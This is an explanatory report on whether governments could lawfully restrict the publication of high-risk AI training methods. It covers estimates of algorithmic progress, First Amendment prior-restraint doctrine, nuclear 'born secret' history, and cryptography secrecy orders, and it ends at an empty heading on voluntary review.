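# Legal and institutional limits on publishing high-risk AI algorithmic insights

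## What an algorithmic insight is and what the law lets people publish

An algorithmic insight is a method, design or training technique that makes an AI system more capable or cheaper to build. For most of the field's history, AI researchers have published such methods in papers that anyone may read and copy. In other fields, the United States government has at times blocked, delayed or discouraged the publication of research, including work on nuclear weapons, cryptography and dangerous viruses. Some policy researchers now argue that the riskiest AI methods may call for similar treatment. Whether a government could lawfully treat them this way depends on what kind of thing an algorithmic insight is and on what people may publish when no special rule applies.

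The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data, algorithms and compute (the computing power used to train or run a system) as three inputs to AI progress. Algorithmic advances take very different forms. One is a new network design, such as the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which today's chatbots use. Its main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer compares all the words in a passage at once. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds at a range of small sizes and estimated that, at 2017 computing budgets, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute to perform as well as a transformer.

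Mixture-of-experts designs are a more modest example. They split a network into many sub-networks and send each fragment of text through only a few, which reduces computation. Gundlach and colleagues take the gain to be about 2x, a figure from earlier literature. Reinforcement learning on reasoning changes the training rather than the network. A model that can already write works through problems step by step, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released models of this kind in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for one in January 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by the researcher Anson Ho, lists a gain of roughly 10x from early reasoning models on two sets of science and mathematics questions.

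An algorithmic insight is a method for training models, whereas model weights are the numbers that a training run produces. Someone who copies the weights gets one working system, while someone who learns the method still needs chips, data and engineers to use it but can then apply it to every model they train. Officials can count chips and companies can lock up weight files, but a method may fit on a page or in somebody's memory.

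The line between methods and data is less clear. Ho argues that much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress came from better training data, including text that larger models wrote for smaller ones to learn from. In an early example of this technique, called distillation, a small language model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the compute. The data themselves are not an algorithmic insight, but a method for making or filtering them is, because it is a training technique.

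### The compute multiplier

Researchers measure an insight by its compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) arithmetic operations gives the same performance as training with the old method on C operations. With a multiplier of 2, a result that used to take 10²⁶ operations takes 5 × 10²⁵. A developer can also use the same compute as before and get a better model, one that would have taken twice as much compute with the old method.

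Algorithmic improvements compound. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so at that rate, what only the richest developers can do now would take a ninth of the compute in two years.

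A single number for an insight's value can mislead, however, because some insights help more when people have more chips. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9x at an easy performance target and 29x at a harder one, and it kept growing with scale. Most of the smaller tweaks they tested gave the same gain at every size. Multiplying the separate gains together can also mislead. One set of improvements whose separate multipliers implied 21.7x delivered 7.9x in combination. Any rule that singled out methods worth more than 5x would have to fix the scale and the baseline, and lawyers could dispute both.

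### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is that the training compute needed for a given level of language-model performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Most later estimates of this rate are higher, and all of them are rough.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They assumed that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, C = k log F + b, where F is the compute, k is how much capability rises with log F, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama, Meta's openly released models, because within a family the recipe stays the same and only the compute changes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models,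 so better methods had the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on k, and each family has only four models from which to estimate it. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The full range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. Counting only the models with the best methods for their date, they get about 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

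Aaron Scher's estimate is considerably higher. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that set a new record for least compute at each capability level. This measures catch-up progress, the speed at which others become able to repeat a leader's results with less compute, which is the right measure for a debate about publication. The median trend was 16x a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgment was 60x. His overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. MIRI has a stake in the result, since faster catch-up strengthens its case for a halt.

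| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Range | 10²⁶ operations today become, in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, leading models | 6x | 1x–50x | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, 2025 | Training, catch-up | 20x | 2x–200x | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Training, all stages | 10x | 2x–50x | 10²⁴ |
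| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running models | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x | Not a training estimate |

The last column is calculated from the central figures. The ranges are not all of the same kind, since the one for the 2024 paper is a later recalculation reported by Epoch AI. Ho's own best guess is 10x, though he says it could easily change. Published figures run from 1.1x to 300x. Each trend rests on few data points because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used and benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the 2024 paper could overstate progress by a factor of up to nine, because it treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date.

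The newest estimate measures something slightly different, which is how fast the compute needed to run a finished model falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5x a year. Tadepalli relies most on the falling price of open models, the same kind of evidence from which *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives about 3x, so the two figures are not independent. He also notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. The evidence therefore supports little more than a rough rate of "several times a year".

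### Why some want limits

The simplest argument for limits is that published methods let more people train dangerous models sooner. If a frontier model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and training costs then fall several-fold each year, people with modest budgets can soon train an equally dangerous model without the safeguards the first developer may have added.

Algorithmic insights could also undermine any controls that governments place on chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, explains that chips are a convenient point of control because advanced training takes many of them, large numbers are easy to detect and count, and few companies make them. Better methods weaken that control by reducing the compute that training requires. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), regulators would have to keep lowering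 any threshold based on training compute, and at some point a dangerous run would fit on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, control through chips would probably be hopeless.

Barnett and Scher observe that open training techniques help other countries catch up with the United States. They say an American government would care about this, but they call racing for a national lead highly dangerous.

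The strength of the access argument depends partly on whether the largest gains appear only at large scale, which is unsettled. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that they do. If they are right, published insights have helped rich developers more than small ones, and a lone terrorist with a few graphics cards gains less than a headline multiplier suggests, while a rival state with its own data centres gets the full gain. But their evidence at large scale is thin, because their experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and they extrapolate to 10²³.

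A remark in Ho's essay also raises a practical objection. Reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on the small models of 2019 and became useful only once models had grown, so a censor reading an early paper on the idea would have had little reason to stop it. However, Gundlach and colleagues trace 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and quantity of training text. If that pattern holds, a censor would need to catch only a few papers, provided someone could recognise them in time.

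Barnett and Scher posed the question of limits in its present form in May 2025. Section 2.3.5 of their agenda concerns algorithmic secrets, meaning insights that their holders have not made public. They observe that companies increasingly keep such insights to themselves for commercial reasons, and they suggest that "governments and AI developers may need to restrict what information can be published". They ask, without answering, what legal precedent and institutional capacity exist, and list as candidates classified information, secrecy orders on patents, the nuclear doctrine that some information is "born secret", court orders against publication, and export controls on weapons technology.

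### The default in the United States

Ordinary classification is a weak tool for restricting the publication of algorithmic insights. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets an official classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The order does not cover a method that an AI company develops with its own staff and money, however dangerous the method may be, though it could cover one developed under a defence contract. The main exception is nuclear information, which a separate statute makes secret whoever creates it.

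National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, is the governing policy for government-funded research. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research. The results of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security requires control, the government is to use classification. An agency that funds a university's work on AI training methods should therefore either classify the work or leave it open, without imposing restrictions short of classification. Because the directive is presidential policy, a president can withdraw it. It also does little for a company's in-house research, which is proprietary almost by definition.

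Congress could pass a broader statute, but it would be subject to the First Amendment, particularly the rule against prior restraint. A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication, as opposed to a penalty afterwards. The Supreme Court laid the foundation for the rule in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it held that Minnesota could not silence a scandal-mongering newspaper in advance by shutting it down under a nuisance law. The Court allowed for exceptional cases, such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

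Forty years later the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) the Court refused by six votes to three, even though the documents were classified, and repeated that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption of invalidity. The test lawyers now cite comes from the concurrence of Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, who could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

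Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. Whether it survived might depend on persuading a court that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) meets Stewart's test. They expect the First Amendment to protect academic research on AI and probably commercial research too, although courts may give commercial research less protection. They think it likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a finished model than stop a professor from explaining how to build one.

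Stewart's test fits algorithmic insights badly. The damage is hardly direct, because someone else has to obtain chips, train a model and misuse it before any harm occurs. It is hardly immediate either, since those steps take at least months. It would be irreparable, because nobody can recall a method once it is public. The damage from a paper with a general 3x improvement would surely not meet the test. The government would have its best case against a result that turned an existing, widely available model into a weapon overnight, but most algorithmic insights are nothing like that.

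By default, an American academic without classified funding who finds a tenfold multiplier may publish it immediately. The same discovery made inside a company usually stays there, because employment contracts and trade secret law bind the people who know it. The government has no part in that decision. Even export controls, which can treat a conversation with a foreign colleague as an export, largely exempt published research.

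### The European Union and China

European law also starts from openness, but its rule against prior restraint is less absolute. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares scientific research free of constraint, and its treaties leave national security to the member states, so any power to classify a private researcher's work would have to come from national law. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind every member state, held in a 1991 case about a former British spy's memoirs that prior restraints are not forbidden in themselves but require the most careful scrutiny. China gives the state far more room to impose limits. Its state secrets law covers science and technology, and its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In practice, Chinese AI companies have been notably open, and ChinaTalk's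 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) attributes much of their worldwide adoption to their habit of publishing weights and architectures. On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed adding 14 prohibitions and 26 licence requirements to the catalogue, many of them on AI. The additions are still a draft, but companies must already register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad or pass control of them to a foreign owner. Publishing a paper does not require registration, though the ministry has reserved the right to extend the requirement to other activities.

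## Nuclear research: secret by law from the moment it exists

Under United States law, an idea about how to build a nuclear weapon is secret as soon as someone has it and stays secret until the government releases it. In other fields, a private person may publish an idea unless the government finds grounds to stop it. Congress wrote the nuclear rule in 1946, seven years after physicists tried to get a similar result by agreeing among themselves not to publish.

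### The physicists' agreement of 1939 and 1940

The attempt to keep nuclear research secret began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution. In 1933 he saw that if one particle could make an atomic nucleus emit two more, and each of those did the same to another nucleus, the chain reaction might release enormous energy. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), recounts from letters and interviews how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought his mechanism unworkable, as it then was, and found scientific secrecy alien.

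In January 1939 Szilard, then in New York, learned of uranium fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and he regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, warning that fission might make bombs possible and that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if the New York group agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

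The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee physicist, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. At the end of the month Szilard's circle cabled Paris with a plan that would let physicists keep credit for their discoveries. They would send papers to journals as usual to fix the date of discovery, but the journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

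Joliot refused, replying that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported a Washington experiment on neutrons from uranium. Szilard pointed out that the experiment concerned a different and harmless effect. The French had other reasons, which Weart pieced together from their recollections. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics were promoting. If a competitor published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected manuscripts circulating in four countries to reach Germany anyway.

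On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Georg Joos wrote to the German education ministry, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office, and George Thomson warned the British government. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official nuclear research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. This is the best evidence in the episode that one publication can start a weapons programme, although scientists in Germany had discovered fission itself and that discovery was already widely known.

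After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals still published fission research and the US government's uranium committee declined to act. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design in February 1940. He also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, who would be giving up publications their careers depended on.

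Through a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His reviewers passed the papers around by mail, cleared the harmless ones and limited the others to a small circle of researchers. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, whereas Weart puts it around the start of June. Within a few weeks of the proposal, the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

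Breit had advantages that Szilard lacked a year earlier. France was collapsing, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months before he would have opposed any such procedure. Nearly all important American physics papers also passed through one editor's office. But AI researchers commonly post papers online themselves, so anyone attempting the same today would have no comparable office through which to screen them.

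Even so, the system missed a dangerous paper. Louis Turner at Princeton had agreed to hold back a prediction that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In mid-June the *Physical Review* printed a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of the first step in that process. They had not seen the connection with fission. Secrecy also did harm, as *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (Quist, 2002) describes. Breit's secretiveness about later research, together with another official's failure to circulate a British report on the bomb, probably delayed the American project significantly. A Soviet expert noticed how few American articles on the atomic nucleus were appearing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

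### The withheld graphite measurement

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In April 1940 Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who acted as the group's patron, eventually asked him to keep it secret. The following January, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption in German graphite. The German project turned to heavy water, which it never obtained in sufficient quantity.

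Weart thought that publishing the American number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Quist took a similar view, and Mark and Scher quote his account to support their case for classifying AI research.

The German reports suggest the opposite, according to *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024). Both sides let neutrons spread through a block of graphite, measured how far they travelled (L) and calculated absorption from σₐ = 1/(3N²σₛL²), where N is the density of carbon atoms and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both took σₛ from an old measurement that was about a fifth too low, so both overstated absorption. Park and colleagues recalculated the results with the modern value. Absorption is in millibarns, and lower is better.

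| Graphite | Absorption, wartime figure | Absorption, corrected | Corrected impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade, US | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, US | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, purified for the first reactor, US | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The value for pure carbon is 3.2. The German graphite contained far more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi's group considered. Bothe mistakenly blamed the carbon itself because an earlier test had found no boron in such graphite. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months, and the German army knew the sample had been impure when it reviewed the project in February 1942. It still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. American petroleum coke, the raw material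 for the best graphite, had stopped reaching Germany in January 1940, and steelmakers needed the coke that was available. The Americans found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and used wartime priority powers to take over a manufacturer's production.

Publication would also have told the Germans less than the older story implies. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted in 1939 that pure carbon would have an absorption of 3 millibarns, the figure Fermi and Anderson reported in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect that Fermi and Anderson reached it by luck, since their experiment had errors. Seeing the figure in print might have made Bothe suspect his sample sooner. A Siemens manager did claim in 1947 that his firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans wanted 250 tons for their large experiment. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today,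 summarises the historian Mark Walker's broader explanation that German officials and scientists did not expect a bomb to be ready in time for a war they thought they would win quickly. The graphite episode is therefore weak evidence that withholding a paper can stop a rival, since a lack of suitable material explains the German decision better.

### Restricted Data

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the war, replaced voluntary restraint with compulsory secrecy, which for the first time in the United States covered many employees of private companies and universities. Some scientists thought it pointless to continue this after the war. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, describes how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish the answer, despite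 the War Department's disapproval. Former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". Congress nevertheless kept the wartime controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the field, and in the revised Act of 1954.

Both Acts use a category called Restricted Data. The 1954 definition covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

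The definition of Restricted Data depends only on subject matter, not on who discovered the information, who paid for the work or whether an official has ever seen it. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) noted in *'Born Classified'*, a *New York Law Journal* article, that under this theory the government need not show that anyone had classified the information or taken it from the state. Ordinary classification does not reach purely private work, but a university physicist who worked out a new weapon design at home would immediately hold Restricted Data.

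Section 142 of the 1954 Act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, sets out how information leaves the category. The Commission, whose role here has passed to the Department of Energy, must "from time to time" identify and declassify data that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". It must also keep all the data under continuous review. If the data relate mainly to the military use of weapons, the Defense Department has to agree, and the president settles any dispute. The two departments can also move such data out of the category and protect them as ordinary defence secrets. Since 2013 they have been able to move weapon designs back into it.

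Under these rules, information stays secret unless an official reviews it and decides to release it. The Act also directs officials to permit and encourage the spread of scientific information about atomic energy, so that researchers can exchange ideas and criticism. But this is a guiding principle for the agency, and a researcher who wants to publish cannot rely on it alone.

The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe the data will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. It also lets the government ask a court for an injunction before any disclosure takes place. Such an injunction is a prior restraint, and one magazine tested the government's power to obtain one.

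### *United States v. The Progressive*

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He and his editors wanted to show that government secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. The managing editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of the text were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined, and on 8 March the government sued.

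The government conceded that some of the material was public, but argued that Morland had combined scattered facts with a core of information that no one had published, which made the article dangerous even where the individual facts were not. The defendants answered that any diligent reader could find the same information, and that publishing the article would not cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

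Judge Warren's March 1979 opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until trial. By his own account, it was the first of its kind against a publication in American history. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need large, sophisticated industry and a team of able scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation move faster by sparing it blind alleys. As an example, he cited Joliot's team, whose equation for the chain reaction left out a basic feature, an omission no other physicist noticed for about a year.

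Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe cherished rights, though a later court could correct that, while wrongly allowing publication could result in thermonuclear war. He compared the technical passages to wartime troop movements, the exception that the Supreme Court had allowed in *Near v. Minnesota*. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and, most importantly, no statute had covered them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covered Morland's article. He added that he would have granted the order even without the statute.

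Warren interpreted the test in the government's favor. He dropped the word "surely" from Justice Stewart's wording and counted it as damage that publication "could materially reduce the time" certain countries needed to build a hydrogen bomb. A court that adopted Warren's version could restrain a paper on AI training merely because it would help a rival state catch up sooner. But Warren was considering what he called the most destructive weapon in history, and few courts would treat a cheaper way to train a chatbot as comparably dangerous.

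He had hoped to avoid ruling. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he offered to appoint five mediators from weapons science, the media and the law to negotiate over the disputed passages. The parties did not accept, and he issued the injunction the same day.

It turned out that the government had mistakenly declassified two of its own reports on hydrogen weapons, and that both had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Newspapers and a magazine had meanwhile printed parts of the story. In a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (June 1979), Warren refused to lift the injunction. He held that an official's error did not put a document in the public domain, and that the press reports were speculative while Morland was precise. He could not say whether any foreign agent had read the declassified reports. According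 to EBSCO, an online reference service, the department also classified a letter in which physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory had told Senator John Glenn where the supposed secret was already in print. Seven newspapers then published the letter.

The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the secret information, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Because the case ended there, no higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, although Warren had expected it to reach the Supreme Court. His opinion doesn't bind other judges, but it remains useful to anyone defending a similar law as a rare example of an American court stopping a technical publication. The injunction lasted only a few months, however, and failed to keep the information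 secret.

### Commercial methods

The Act applies to businesses as well as journalists. An Australian company privately developed SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers, before the United States government classified it. SILEX is the nearest nuclear equivalent to an AI company's own training method, and its private funding and commercial purpose did not exempt it from the born-secret rule.

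Secrecy also conflicts with patenting, which normally requires publication. The Act bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and provides compensation for inventors who lose rights as a result. The Atomic Energy Commission's Patent Compensation Board heard these claims. Kowarski, who had helped Joliot decide to publish in 1939, testified before it in 1967.

A similar law for AI would probably harm companies less than these examples suggest, because a laboratory can profit from a secret training method by using it, and many already choose to keep theirs secret. Academics, start-ups and developers of open models would stand to lose the most, because they depend on other people's publications or make their names by publishing.

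### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. The comparison works best for methods that need a lot of computing power. Someone who reads a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which requires facilities that are expensive and hard to hide. Similarly, someone who reads about an improvement that helps only in the largest training runs still has to obtain a data centre. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains appear at scale, the comparison fits the insights that matter most.

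The comparison with nuclear secrecy breaks down for methods that run on hardware people already own. Chip makers have sold large numbers of AI chips around the world, and a method that cuts the cost of training or running a model immediately makes each of them more useful. No published paper has done the same for natural uranium. Nuclear secrecy could therefore fail, as it did in 1979, without giving anyone a bomb, because the materials were still controlled. Secrecy about AI methods would often be the only safeguard.

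Supporters can reply that if governments cannot recall the chips, keeping methods secret matters even more, because better methods make dangerous training possible on existing hardware. Mark and Scher would also combine secrecy with government approval before developers train or release advanced models, much as the nuclear system combines secrecy with control of materials. They accept that much of the science behind the bomb was public before 1940, but see a case for restricting what came afterwards. They argue that the system worked, citing the small number of nuclear states, which they put at nine, and the absence of any widely publicised report of a nuclear weapon in private hands.

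That record does not show how much secrecy contributed, because the scarcity of fissile material would have produced much the same result. The German graphite decision suggests that material was a tighter constraint than secrecy even during the war.

A similar legal category for AI would also be hard to define. Restricted Data concerns a few physical things that most scientists never work with. Training methods are harder to separate by subject, since one that makes a model better at translating may also make it better at designing a pathogen. A definition that covered all data on the design of capable AI systems would include the daily work of an entire industry, while a narrower one would require someone to judge each method's danger in advance, which McMillan and Abelson could not do for their own paper.

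Secrecy can plausibly delay competitors. Warren gave great weight to this delay, noting that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test. But researchers working on the same problem often reach the same answer. Paris and Columbia detected the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, and in January 1941 Fermi and Bothe, on opposite sides of the war, burned their graphite to look for impurities within about two weeks of each other. Most improvements in AI are small and have substitutes, so withholding one might delay a competitor by months. Withholding a method as valuable as the transformer could delay competitors for longer, if its discoverers recognised its value before publishing it.

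## Code-making research: secrecy orders, voluntary review and the courts

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, has no equivalent of the born-secret rule. When university researchers began publishing strong codes in the 1970s, American officials who wanted to stop them had to use laws Congress had written mainly for other purposes, or ask for cooperation. They issued secrecy orders on patent applications, persuaded academics to submit papers for review, and required licences to export encryption software.

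The officials most concerned worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the United States government and breaks those of other countries. A published code helps anyone who wants to hide messages from the agency, including foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. It also protects banks, companies and private citizens from eavesdroppers.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

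A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for publishing the invention. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suspend this exchange. Patent office staff screen applications and show the sensitive ones to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other agencies that the president has designated. According to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025), if the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The commissioner cannot weigh the agency's judgment against the inventor's interests. The judgment is also hard for outsiders to check, because the agencies had not released the criteria they use, as noted by the Federation of American Scientists (2018), which tracks government secrecy.

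While an order is in force, the office grants no patent and the inventor may not disclose the invention. An order lasts one year, but PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* notes that the government can renew it a year at a time, and the Act sets no limit on renewals. An inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can lose the right to a patent. To prevent American inventors from avoiding the system by filing abroad, the Act also requires them to get a licence for any foreign patent application made within six months of applying at home.

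Inventors can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. They apply first to the agency that asked for the order and can sue if they reject its offer. Proving the loss is difficult because an inventor has to show what customers would have paid for an invention that the order kept them from seeing.

At the end of September 2024 there were 6,471 orders in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. These are the totals by fiscal year:

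| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in force at year end | 5,915 | 5,976 | 6,057 | 6,155 | 6,471 |
| New orders | 45 | 61 | 87 | 125 | 356 |
| Orders lifted | 8 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 40 |
| New orders on private inventors | 21 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| New orders the NSA requested | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new orders in 2024. The NSA requested only two of the 674 issued over the five years, so it now almost never uses the power that caused trouble in 1978. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders cover inventions the government helped develop. The others, which officials call "John Doe" orders, apply to private inventors and businesses. The Federation considers these constitutionally suspect because they are prior restraints on private speech, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on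 them.

The Invention Secrecy Act would do little to stop the publication of AI methods. It covers only people who apply for a patent. A company that wants to keep a training method secret does not have to apply, and neither does an academic who wants to give one away. American law also lets inventors publish first and apply within a year, and a secrecy order would then come too late to keep the method secret.

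### The disputes of 1977 and 1978

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Until then, governments had done nearly all the serious work on codes. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published the paper. He warned that publishing or presenting such research without a licence might break the arms export rules, which covered technical data on encryption. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but journalists soon discovered it. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found no evidence that the agency had prompted his letter.

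The IEEE replied that its authors were responsible for complying with the law. Stanford's lawyers were ready to defend Hellman but worried about his students, who had less protection and more to lose. The letter had no legal force, but it led Hellman to present the students' results himself at a conference at Cornell University that October.

In April 1978 the patent office issued secrecy orders on two private code-making inventions. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was a voice scrambler for telephones and radios, which Carl Nicolai of Seattle and three partners had developed with their own money. Both men complained to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested publicly on his behalf. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's later in the year. The orders drew far more attention to the inventions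 than ordinary patents would have.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. The State Department nevertheless kept the rules largely unchanged, and no court ruled on the point until a graduate student sued in the 1990s. A restriction that courts would probably strike down can still discourage publication for years if nobody wants to challenge it.

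### Voluntary review

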